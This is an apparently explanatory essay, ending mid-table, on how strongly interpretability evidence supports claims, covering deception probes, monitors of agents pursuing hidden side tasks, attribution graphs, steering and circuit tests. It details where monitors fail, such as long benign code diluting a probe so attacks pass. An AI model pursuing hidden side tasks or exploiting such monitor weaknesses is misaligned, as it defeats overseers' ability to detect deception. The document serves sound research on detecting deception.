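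Anyone running a monitor would have to choose its probe in advance. On artificial data with 16 known types of deception, the probe made for each type ranked among the top three for 8 types and beat the standard probe for 12. Natarajan and colleagues say this suggests that the larger gain is achievable when the type is known beforehand. The results better support the weaker claim that matching the probe to the type usually helps.

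The researchers also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC, while the layer and the facts explained less than 3 per cent each. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive and not particular content. That may be right, but these shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They tried three layers and a dozen sets of simple facts, which may have differed from one another much less than the instructions did. Papers have a clear reason to print the exact instructions, since a "deception probe" trained with different ones can behave differently.

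### What a high AUROC can hide

A claim that a probe can monitor for deception needs to include the probe's recall at a low, stated false positive rate, because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use for monitoring. Suppose 3 per cent of honest replies are fiction, and the probe scores all of them above every deceptive reply and all other honest replies below every deceptive reply. The AUROC is 0.97. But if the monitor may wrongly flag only 1 per cent of honest replies, its threshold has to be set among the fiction scores, where it catches no deception.

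Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report this figure in *Telling FIBS* for probes they published in October 2026. To avoid disputes about what deception is, they target knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model makes while believing them false. In their training data, the conversation normally shows what the model believes, as when a tool returns one result and the model reports another. This definition excludes statements that are misleading but true.

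In one test, BashArena, AI agents carried out computer tasks, and in some runs their instructions also gave them a hidden side task. A language model judged which steps served the side task, and every step from the first of these onwards counted as positive. The negatives were the earlier steps from those runs and all steps from honest runs. Including the earlier steps is a good choice because the agent has already received the hidden instruction, so a probe that detected only the instruction would raise false alarms on them.

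After each step, the researchers added a question asking whether the agent had taken actions towards a hidden side task. They filled in "No" and "Yes" as answers in turn and used the difference between the probe's two scores. For an agent based on the open model Qwen3.5-397B, the results were:

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reading the transcript | 0.976 | 35% |
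| The agent's own model, reading the transcript | 0.957 | 42% |
| Probe | 0.980 | 73% |

The probe and Haiku have nearly equal AUROCs, but the probe catches twice as many of the positive steps. The agent's own model has the lowest AUROC and still catches more than Haiku. For 0.6 per cent of the steps, Haiku refused to give a score or its provider blocked the request. The researchers gave these steps the highest suspicion score, so any honest ones counted towards Haiku's 1 per cent false-positive limit, which may explain part of its low recall. On agents based on two other models, the same type of probe had recalls of 66 and 92 per cent.

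These results are much stronger than those of Natarajan and colleagues, but they come from larger models, a more complex probe that combines six layers, a narrower target, and agents that were instructed to pursue the side task. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test's own negatives, which fixes the false positive rate at 1 per cent on that test, but the rate could be higher on new material. The runs averaged 66 steps, so even a true rate of 1 per cent would produce about two false alarms for every three honest runs of that length. They acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

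### A single reply just over the threshold

Suppose that 730 of 1,000 deceptive replies and 10 of 1,000 honest ones exceed a probe's threshold. Exceeding the threshold then has a likelihood ratio of 73 in favor of deception. But most of those deceptive replies may score far above the threshold, while the honest ones cluster close to it. If the band just above the threshold contains 20 of the deceptive replies and 4 of the honest ones, the likelihood ratio for a reply in that band is only 5. Applying 73 to a borderline reply would greatly overstate the evidence that it is deceptive.

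A borderline result may also depend on the random start of the probe's training. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starts and found that performance could vary substantially. A reply just over one probe's threshold could easily fall below another's, so scoring it with several retrained probes is a sensible first check.

If a reply scores slightly above a probe's threshold, a researcher can report that, and add that 1 per cent of honest replies in a named test set also exceed the threshold. This is a reason to examine the reply more closely, but not to call it deceptive. Kramár and colleagues build this closer examination into their system with two thresholds. They use the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the prompts in between. With about 8 per cent of prompts going to the language model, the combination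 made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though they note that the error bars are wide.

### A probe that works on one dataset and fails on another

Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on part of each of the ten datasets and tested it on the rest. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them. The activations therefore contain something that separates honest from deceptive replies in nearly every dataset, although the standard probe often missed it. This could be a difference in topic or style, so the results support only the claim that each probe separates the two kinds of reply in its own dataset.

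If a probe's AUROC stays high on new material but its false positive rate jumps, all the scores may have shifted together, and a new threshold could fix the problem. If the AUROC falls to near 0.5, no threshold will help. An AUROC of 0.374 means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones. Flipping the scores would give 0.626, but someone monitoring new material wouldn't know to flip them.

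Kramár and colleagues' basic linear probe missed 13.7 per cent of attacks in short prompts and 99.1 per cent of attacks hidden in very long ones. They traced this failure to the probe averaging its score over all tokens, which lets a large amount of harmless code outweigh a short malicious request. If 50 tokens score +4 and the other 950 score −1, the average is −0.75, and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but makes every token a possible source of false alarms. One version that did this missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 per cent of ordinary long prompts.

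The basic probe's overall error was only 6.2 per cent because the formula weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Readers can see the failure on long prompts only because the paper lists false alarms and misses separately for each of nine test sets. The paper also reports that no method is best on all nine. For further experiments, the researchers chose a probe with slightly higher error than another because the chosen probe's results varied less.

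The paper states one result less carefully, saying that one of its probes outperforms all the language models tested. That probe had an overall error of 2.50 per cent, against 2.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Elsewhere, the paper describes its best probes as comparable to these two models at a fraction of the cost, which fits the results better.

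## What attributions and interventions support

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To find out what the model uses, researchers either estimate how much a feature contributed to an output (an attribution) or change the feature and see how the output changes (an intervention). Attributions take little compute because a single gradient calculation covers every feature. Interventions need a separate run for each change, but they measure the feature's effect instead of estimating it.

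### Gradient times activation

Suppose a model's score for answering "yes" depends on two features:

$$s = 2f_1 + 4f_2$$

On some prompt, $f_1 = 3$ and $f_2 = 1$, so the score is 10. The gradient for a feature is how much the score rises per unit of that feature, which is 2 for $f_1$ and 4 for $f_2$. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's activation gives attributions of 6 and 4. The attributions add up to the score, and removing either feature lowers the score by exactly that feature's attribution.

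This works perfectly only because the formula is linear. Suppose a later layer caps the score at 8:

$$s = \min(8,\; 2f_1 + 4f_2)$$

The score on the same prompt is now 8, and a tiny change in either feature does not affect it. Both gradients are therefore zero, and so are both attributions. But removing $f_1$ lowers the score to 4, removing $f_2$ lowers it to 6, and removing both lowers it to 0. A gradient estimates the effect of a very small change, so it can be a very poor estimate of the effect of removing a feature.

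Attributions also depend on a baseline, the value with which the researcher compares each activation:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \frac{\partial s}{\partial f_i}\,(f_i - b_i)$$

The calculation above used a baseline of zero. Suppose $f_1$ has an activation of 2.5 on nearly every prompt, while $f_2$ is usually inactive. With these usual values as the baseline, the attributions in the linear example become 1 and 4, making $f_2$ the main contributor. Both rankings are correct, but the first is relative to the features being absent and the second is relative to a typical prompt. A published ranking therefore means little without its baseline.

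*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof that no attribution method can meet a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. It also cites experiments in which researchers altered an input so that the prediction stayed the same while the attribution changed arbitrarily. A high attribution is therefore a good reason to test a feature, but it doesn't measure what the feature did.

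### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses this calculation to build attribution graphs. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but imitates a computation instead of reconstructing an activation. Its features reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. The researchers then replace those layers with the features to get a substitute model made of parts that people can try to label.

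For each prompt, the substitute model uses the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and holds them fixed. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations, an error term makes up the difference. The direct influence of one feature on another is then linear, so activation times weight gives the exact strength of each connection within the substitute. The substitute also produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

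With the largest transcoder and no error terms, an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for this model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

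Ameisen and colleagues score individual graphs in two ways. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that they can trace through features all the way back to the prompt. The completeness score, which allows partial credit, is the share of the input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error terms. One example graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80.

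A replacement score of 0.61 means that 61 per cent of the influence in the graph starts outside the error terms, which nobody can interpret, and 39 per cent starts in them. The 61 per cent isn't a share of the answer's probability, because the influence calculation ignores whether a connection promotes or suppresses its target and rescales the connections into each node so that they add up to 1.

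A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it before displaying it. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, they show how much each level of pruning loses:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in their papers are simpler still, because the researchers group similar features by hand and show only the groups they find most interesting. They deliberately don't score these diagrams, which often leave out dull but necessary parts such as "this is a maths problem". So readers can't tell from the scores above how much of the computation a diagram with six boxes covers.

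In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes that prove certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. These cases support the claim that the model sometimes plans a rhyme in advance, but not that it usually does. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model wasn't planning or the transcoder lacked the right features.

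Attribution graphs also fail in systematic ways. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that activates on tokens following "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified option B as correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. When a request to write malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. Graphs may therefore be least informative on unusual prompts, which include many of those that matter for safety.

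When a graph covers only part of an output, a researcher can claim that the substitute model contains a certain path and say how much of the influence the graph leaves unexplained. The graph alone doesn't justify claiming that this path produced the answer in the original model. The graph is also weak evidence that something was absent. A graph without a deception feature doesn't rule out a role for deception, which could be in the error terms, the attention patterns or a pruned feature. The standard graph also leaves out inactive features, even though a feature's suppression can affect the answer. Lindsey's team found, for example, that some "can't answer" features are inactive when the model recognises a name.

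### Checking a graph against the original model

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to features that promote the word "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this path in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

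This result is strong evidence that the "Texas" features help determine which capital the model names, because the model gave the specific new answer predicted from the graph. General damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce that answer. Some of the influence on the answer may bypass "Texas", since Lindsey's team concluded that a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

Some agreement between graphs and interventions is guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues hold the outputs of several layers at precomputed values during an intervention, so a feature's direct effects within those layers have to match the graph. The informative tests are the knock-on effects on later features and on the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, so the size of that effect is probably an overestimate.

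In a broader, more systematic check over 20 prompts, the researchers removed every feature in each graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a useful guide to which effects will be large. When the researchers disturbed the substitute model and the original in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but their responses differed more over further layers. Claims about short paths are therefore safer than claims about long ones. Outsiders can run such checks on open models with *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a software library tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

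### Ablation, patching and steering

The common interventions change different things, so they support different claims:

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What a change in the output supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets a component to zero or another neutral value | The output depended on this component while the rest was intact |
| Activation patching | Replaces a component's value with its value on another prompt | The component carries a difference between the two prompts that affects the output |
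| Steering | Adds or subtracts a direction at a chosen strength | This amount of this direction can change the output |

Ablation to zero is simple, but zero is an abnormal value for many components, so a drop in performance may come from giving later layers an input they never normally receive. Patching reduces this problem by using a value the model itself produced. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, give the example of "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which the model should complete with a number of at least 73. For comparison, they change 1973 to 1901, which keeps the sentence almost the same but removes the restriction. If patching in one component from the 1901 sentence makes the model accept earlier years, that component helps carry the restriction.

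A successful intervention supports a claim about the prompts the researcher tested. In an example about refusal, Joshi and colleagues accept that intervening at a certain layer changes how often the model refuses under the tested conditions. They don't accept that this layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will extend to new kinds of jailbreak. A patch can also change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway, in which case the effect is real but doesn't show how the model usually produces its answer.

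A null result is even easier to misread, because other parts of the network may compensate. Suppose a feature adds 5 points to an answer's score, and a backup component adds 4 points whenever the feature is missing. Removing the feature then lowers the score by only 1 point instead of 5. Researchers call this self-repair the "hydra effect". A researcher who finds no change can conclude that the output doesn't require the feature on the tested prompts, but not that the feature contributes nothing. Holding later components at their original values during the ablation prevents them from compensating and reveals the feature's direct contribution. Researchers can also check for compensation by removing the suspected backup at the same time.

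### High strengths and random directions

Steering often takes unusually large changes to produce a visible effect. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero didn't meaningfully change the model's predictions. In one case, reversing the sign of a feature that promotes words with a certain letter had little effect, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. For instance, the letter feature was the only one in its group, while a similar group contained six.

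This is a plausible explanation, but a feature in such a dictionary never has a negative activation, so the model never encounters that state in normal use. Suppose a later unit responds only when a feature exceeds 10, and the feature never exceeds 4 on ordinary text. Steering the feature to 20 will change the output, even though the feature never affects that unit on ordinary text. This shows what the model can be pushed into doing, but to learn what the feature normally does, the researcher should measure the effect at several strengths, including those that occur in ordinary text. An effect that grows steadily from the feature's ordinary range upwards is much better evidence than one that appears only at ten times the usual strength.

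Large changes can also disrupt a model regardless of their direction. Suppose steering with a "deception" feature raises the rate of false answers from 5 to 30 per cent. If steering with random directions of the same length raises it to 25 per cent, most of the increase comes from general disruption, and only about 5 points are specific to the feature. A researcher who hadn't tested random directions might have attributed all 25 points to the feature.

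The control intervention has to be the same size as the one being tested, because a smaller change would disrupt the model less. Random directions may be too lenient a control. Ameisen and colleagues note that they can fall in parts of the activation space that the model hardly uses. Randomly chosen features from the same dictionary are a stricter control, which Anthropic used when it suppressed directions related to Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspecting that it was being tested. By the formula for null models, ten random directions can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

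### Two pathways that each suffice

Redundant pathways can also make several explanations fit the same experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a minimal case. The input $X$ is either 0 or 1, two internal nodes copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of the nodes is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

The output therefore always equals the input. A researcher looking for the responsible circuit keeps some nodes and sets the others to 0. Keeping only $A$ reproduces the output perfectly, and so does keeping only $B$. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, since they are the same size and completely interchangeable. At this point, the evidence shows only that either pathway suffices, not that $A$ is the mechanism.

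The researcher can settle the question by setting one node to 1 while the input is 0:

| | Ordinary output | $X = 0$, set $A$ to 1 | $X = 0$, set $B$ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real model | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with only $A$ | $X$ | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with only $B$ | $X$ | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ and $B$ | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting $A$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $B$, because that circuit wrongly predicts an output of 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the real model in every column.

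Removing one node at a time from the full model would also settle this case, if the researcher interprets the results correctly. Removing only $A$ or only $B$ changes nothing, so neither node is the sole mechanism. But a researcher who takes each null result to mean that the node is unused would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both destroys the behaviour.

In this example, the researcher knows both pathways in advance. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody has a general method for finding the interventions that would reveal it. Until someone has one, a paper that has shown a circuit to be sufficient should call it "a circuit that reproduces the behaviour", not "the circuit".

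### Statistical tests for circuits

In 2024, Shi's team developed statistical tests for the usual claims about circuits. They treat a model as a network of connected components, and a circuit as a subset of the connections. An ideal circuit performs the task as well as the full model and contains no unnecessary connections, and removing it leaves nothing relevant to the task in the model.

The performance test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often. A second test checks whether anything relevant remains outside the circuit, by measuring whether the scores of the model without the circuit are statistically independent of the full model's scores. The test for unnecessary connections adds random paths to the circuit and measures the effect of removing them. If removing one of the circuit's own connections has no larger effect, that connection is probably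 unnecessary.

Shi and colleagues ran three tests on six published circuits. The two that researchers had built into artificial models by hand passed all three. The other four were found in trained models. Of these, a circuit for repeating earlier text passed the tests for independence and unnecessary connections, and a circuit for completing software documentation passed only the test for unnecessary connections. The circuits for naming the recipient of a gift and for choosing a later year passed none. Even so, Shi and colleagues report that the discovered circuits were far from random subnetworks, and that removing a fifth of the connections from two of them made little difference.

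The results are easy to overstate in either direction. These tests assume that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against it, so a faulty circuit can pass because there were too few examples to detect the fault. A circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every example fails the performance test, because that test counts wins and ignores their size. Shi and colleagues also designed more flexible tests, in which a significant result counts in the circuit's favour because it is evidence that the circuit is more faithful to the model than random circuits are.

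*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites later work showing that circuits often fail to generalise to new data, and that small changes in the experimental setup can change which circuit researchers find. Exhaustive searches of toy models found many incompatible circuits, even among those that were both faithful and minimal. The paper recommends interchange interventions, which set a component to its value on another input, as in the two-pathway example. These distinguish between circuits better than ablation does, but a high score for one explanation doesn't rule out an incompatible one.

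### Small and inconsistent effects

Suppose a researcher suppresses a feature and misconduct rises from 16 to 36 of 400 responses, or from 4 to 9 per cent. If the responses are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1.6 to 8.4 percentage points. But if the researcher sampled ten responses to each of 40 scenarios, the responses aren't independent, and the researcher should calculate the interval by resampling whole scenarios. If 15 of the 20 extra cases come from two scenarios, the feature may affect misconduct only in those two.

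The researcher also suppresses 20 other features by the same amount. Suppressing these control features raises misconduct by 2 points on average and by at most 4, so about 3 of the original 5 points are specific to the chosen feature. Accuracy on unrelated questions falls from 82 to 79 per cent, which suggests some general disruption. The researcher can report these results in two sentences: "Suppressing the feature raised misconduct by 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.6 to 8.4, while suppressing 20 control features by the same amount raised it by 2 points on average. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 3 points." If the responses came in groups, the interval should come from resampling scenarios.

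An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. If suppressing the feature raises misconduct by 12 points in coding tasks and lowers it by 10 in an equal number of conversations, the average increase is 1 point, which describes neither setting. The report should then give each effect separately, with its own interval and control. Similarly, if a researcher tried five steering strengths and only the highest had an effect, the report should give the other four results alongside it.

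## Choosing words that match the evidence

A researcher who suppresses a feature can report the effect, its uncertainty interval and the control in two sentences, but a title or abstract usually has room for only one verb. "The feature affects refusal", "the feature encodes refusal" and "the feature controls refusal" are different claims that need different evidence, though they may sound like the same finding.

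Joshi and colleagues sort such claims into the three levels, or rungs, of a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An association claim is that two things go together. An intervention claim is that changing one thing changes another. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence for a claim on one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher rung.

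### Refusal on three rungs

Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
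| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | On this prompt, that change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

An intervention result is usually an average over many prompts, which can hide the effect on each one. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 jailbreak prompts, and steering raises this to 60. Steering may have turned 20 harmful answers into refusals. Or it may have turned 40 harmful answers into refusals and 20 refusals into harmful answers. The average is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from it whether steering would have stopped a particular harmful answer.

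A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it to compare the outcomes. A language model is easier to study because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and the random seed fixed. Joshi and colleagues still consider counterfactual claims very hard to verify, partly because the researcher has to specify what stays fixed. A rerun shows the effect of the exact change the researcher made, but it doesn't settle a claim like "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", because nobody knows which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm.

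### Verbs that claim too much

For association, Joshi and colleagues list wording such as "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" and "activates on". For interventions, they list "causally affects", "mediates" and "is sufficient for". They place "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "controls" on the top rung, along with "the circuit" when it implies there is only one.

They also describe six common jumps from a method to wording on a higher rung. The last column below gives wording that stays on the method's own rung:

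| Method | Common wording | Rungs too high | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model encodes X | 2 | X is decodable from this layer |
| Recording which SAE features fire | The model represents X | 2 | This feature activates on texts about X |
| Inspecting attention patterns | This component performs X | 2 | This component's attention concentrates on X |
| Activation patching | This is the circuit for X | 1 | Patching these components changes X on the tested prompts |
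| Steering | This direction controls X | 1 | Adding this direction changes how often X occurs |
| Ablation | This component is necessary for X | 1 | Removing this component reduces X on the tested prompts |

More accurate wording is often available. One paper, which Joshi and colleagues discuss without naming, used interventions to find where a model handles facts. It described its findings with verbs like "stores", but elsewhere it used "mediates", which matches what the interventions showed.

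Joshi and colleagues are inconsistent about "encodes". The codebook for their study of published claims puts it on the top rung, but the checklist they offer to researchers treats "X encodes Y" as an association. Someone who trains a probe and writes "encodes" would therefore pass the checklist, but under the codebook, the claim would be two rungs too high. If they use the verb in both senses, other readers will too, so "is decodable from" is a clearer choice.

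The codebook's top rung also combines claims that need different evidence, including claims about what would have happened on one prompt, that a component is necessary, that a circuit is the only one, and that a model represents or computes something. Making a model refuse one prompt by changing an activation wouldn't show that the activation represents refusal, or that no other circuit could produce it. Elsewhere in the paper, Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate problem from the rungs. The two lower rungs are therefore a good guide to wording, but a researcher who wants to use a verb from the top rung has to say which of these claims they mean.

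### How common the stronger wording is

To estimate how often a claim's wording is stronger than its method supports, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers published between 2021 and 2026. The language model Claude Opus 4.5, under human oversight, assigned one rung to each claim's method and one to its wording. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

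Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 had a gap (53.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 63). The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. Gaps were as common in the body of a paper as in its abstract (53 per cent in each), so lack of space doesn't explain them. They were most common in papers about circuits, at an average of 64 per cent of claims, and least common in applied work, at 35 per cent. For 12 claims, the gap rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb. Counting these as matched lowers the share of claims with a gap to 47 per cent.

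Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then classified the same claims from a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was 0.66 on the method's rung but 0.56 on the wording's rung, below the target of 0.6 they had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the wording of about a third of the claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 per cent across the models, and was 42 per cent for Opus 4.5 this time.

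The choice of coder therefore adds uncertainty that the interval of 44 to 63 per cent leaves out, since that interval reflects only the sampling of papers. Agreement between language models is also limited evidence that they are right, because they were trained on much of the same literature. The 50 papers weren't a random sample, so the figure doesn't estimate a rate for the whole field. The study does support the claim that roughly a third to two-thirds of the claims in these papers are worded above the method's rung.

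Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured how a reader could interpret a sentence, not what its writer meant or whether the finding was correct. For example, several groups had independently replicated the results of one paper whose wording was stronger than its method supported.

### The right rung with weak evidence

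"Deception is decodable from this layer" is the right kind of claim for a probe that is 97 per cent accurate, and also for one that is 56 per cent accurate when sentence length alone gives 54 per cent. Readers therefore can't tell from the kind of claim how strong the evidence is.

Even a paper with well-chosen verbs can overstate a result. Joshi and colleagues cite Kramár and colleagues' work on probes for Gemini as a good example of matching wording to method, because it reports how well the probes perform and makes no claims about mechanisms. But Kramár and colleagues also claim more for one of their probes than their error figures support.

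Joshi and colleagues point out that a label holds only relative to the texts a researcher compared. If the honest texts in a test are also the formal ones, "honesty" and "formality" fit the feature equally well. In that case, "this feature separates honest from dishonest answers in set A" is safer than "this is an honesty feature", though tests on other sets could justify the broader claim.

### Verdict labels

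One way to express strength is to grade a claim by the tests it has passed. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, part of an online framework for assessing claims about how a model's components work, defines five labels. Each requires everything from the rows above it:

| Label | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined concept, a prediction that could fail, and at least one measurement |
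| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism changes the behaviour more than disrupting a random control of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism reproduces the behaviour with little help, the effect is specific to that behaviour, and the result replicates |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the mechanism also appears on new kinds of prompt or in a model of another size |
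| Validated (within scope) | Every component's function is known, and a new quantitative prediction has come true |

Two other labels are outside this order. A claim is "Underdetermined" if the evidence fits several explanations about equally well, and "Disconfirmed" if a prediction failed or the finding turned out to be an artefact of the method.

The weakest kind of evidence limits the label, so even an impressive steering demonstration can't raise a claim above "Proposed" if the underlying measurement is unreliable. Under the framework, each label should also come with the strongest evidence, the weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope, because readers learn much more from these than from the label alone.

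Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features rates them, as a class, between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive". It identifies three main questions that the evidence leaves open: whether a different method finds the same features, whether a different training run does, and whether another label fits as well. For example, a "deception" feature might instead respond to formal language with negation, or to long sentences. Researchers rarely check whether such a feature stays inactive on sarcasm, fiction or hypothetical cases. Steering provides some causal evidence for the strongest features, but it often sets them to five to ten times their typical activation.

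A rating for the whole class is a sensible default for a feature known only from its strongest examples, but it may be too harsh for some features and too generous for others. The rating is based partly on low overlap between training runs, and that overlap varies widely from one SAE to another. A feature that reappears in nearly every run and passes tests on close negatives should be assessed separately.

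The labels also need their definitions beside them, because the framework's pages use them inconsistently. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* ranks "Triangulated" below "Mechanistically supported", the reverse of the order above. It also states that no published paper has reached "Validated", but *Verdicts* lists a small model that learned modular addition as an example of that label.

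Even with agreed definitions, the labels reflect which tests a claim has passed more than how clearly it passed them. A claim with no intervention evidence stays at "Proposed" whether its feature fires twice as often on lies as on honest statements or 200 times as often.

### Phrases tied to likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists also have to put the strength of a match into words, for example when they compare glass on a suspect's coat with a broken window. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015) recommends in its guideline on evaluative reporting that they assign a likelihood ratio first and choose the phrase afterwards. It offers this scale as an illustration:

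| Likelihood ratio | Support for the claim over the alternative |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2–10 | Weak |
| 10–100 | Moderate |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

On this scale, activity in Broca's area, with a ratio of about 2.3, is weak support for language processing. If a reply scores above the threshold of a probe with a ratio of 73, that is moderate support for the reply being deceptive. Strong support begins at 1,000 on this scale, but at 10 by the convention that Poldrack cites for brain imaging. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, call the links between words and numbers arbitrary. SWGDAM, a working group on DNA analysis in the United States, describes verbal scales as conventions reached by consensus and notes that many are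 in use. ENFSI therefore requires a report to indicate the ratio's order of magnitude.

ENFSI's rules about alternatives may be more useful to interpretability researchers than its adjectives. Forensic scientists must compare at least two competing claims. If nobody can formulate an alternative, they must state in the report that it doesn't assess the value of the findings. "The mark could have been made by the defendant's shoe" counts only as a possible explanation, because it doesn't compare that claim with an alternative.

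The alternative hypothesis also has to address the point in dispute, and the scientist shouldn't choose it to maximise the likelihood ratio. In one of ENFSI's examples, a suspect has a victim's DNA on his hands and attributes it to ordinary social contact. The DNA findings are vastly more probable if the DNA came from the victim than if it came from a stranger, but the dispute is about how it got there, not whose it is. A court could easily mistake the huge ratio for evidence of an assault. An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake by citing how well a feature separates lies from true statements when everybody knows the model's reply was false and the open question is whether it was a lie or a mistake.

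Readers often misunderstand such phrases. ENFSI warns that they may take "weak support for the claim" to mean support for the alternative, and requires an extra explanation where this could happen. Morrison and colleagues quote an earlier review which found that jurors often undervalue forensic evidence and vary widely in how they interpret verbal expressions, but rank them in roughly the right order. They reviewed 17 papers themselves and concluded that this research doesn't establish the best way to present a likelihood ratio. None of the studies tested phrases of the form "these findings are much more probable if the claim is true than if the alternative is true", which express the ratio most directly.

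People can also confuse strong support with a high probability. On ENFSI's scale, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 is strong support, but it raises a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 to only 9 per cent.

Some of this reasoning has counterparts in interpretability. Mechanistic Validity defines "Underdetermined" as evidence about equally probable under each explanation, a likelihood ratio near 1. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes that researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, much as ENFSI asks forensic scientists to write down what they expect before examining an item. Neither the definition nor the proposal shows whether a verbal scale would help readers of interpretability papers, and the studies of jurors can't settle that either.

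ENFSI allows experts to base the ratio on judgement when data are lacking, but these judgements can be poor. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners misjudged how common certain features were by 20 percentage points on average. Interpretability researchers seldom have to guess, because they can usually count how often a feature fires.

### One sentence at four levels of evidence

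Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a lamp is in stock, although the stock list in its prompt shows none. A feature labelled "deception" fires on the reply, and a researcher writes: "The deception feature shows that the model knowingly lied to the customer." Each row below adds to the evidence in the rows above it, and gives a sentence the researcher could defend:

| Evidence | Sentence it supports |
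|---|---|
| A label written from the feature's strongest examples | "A feature that a language model labelled 'deception' fired on the false reply. Nobody has tested the label." |
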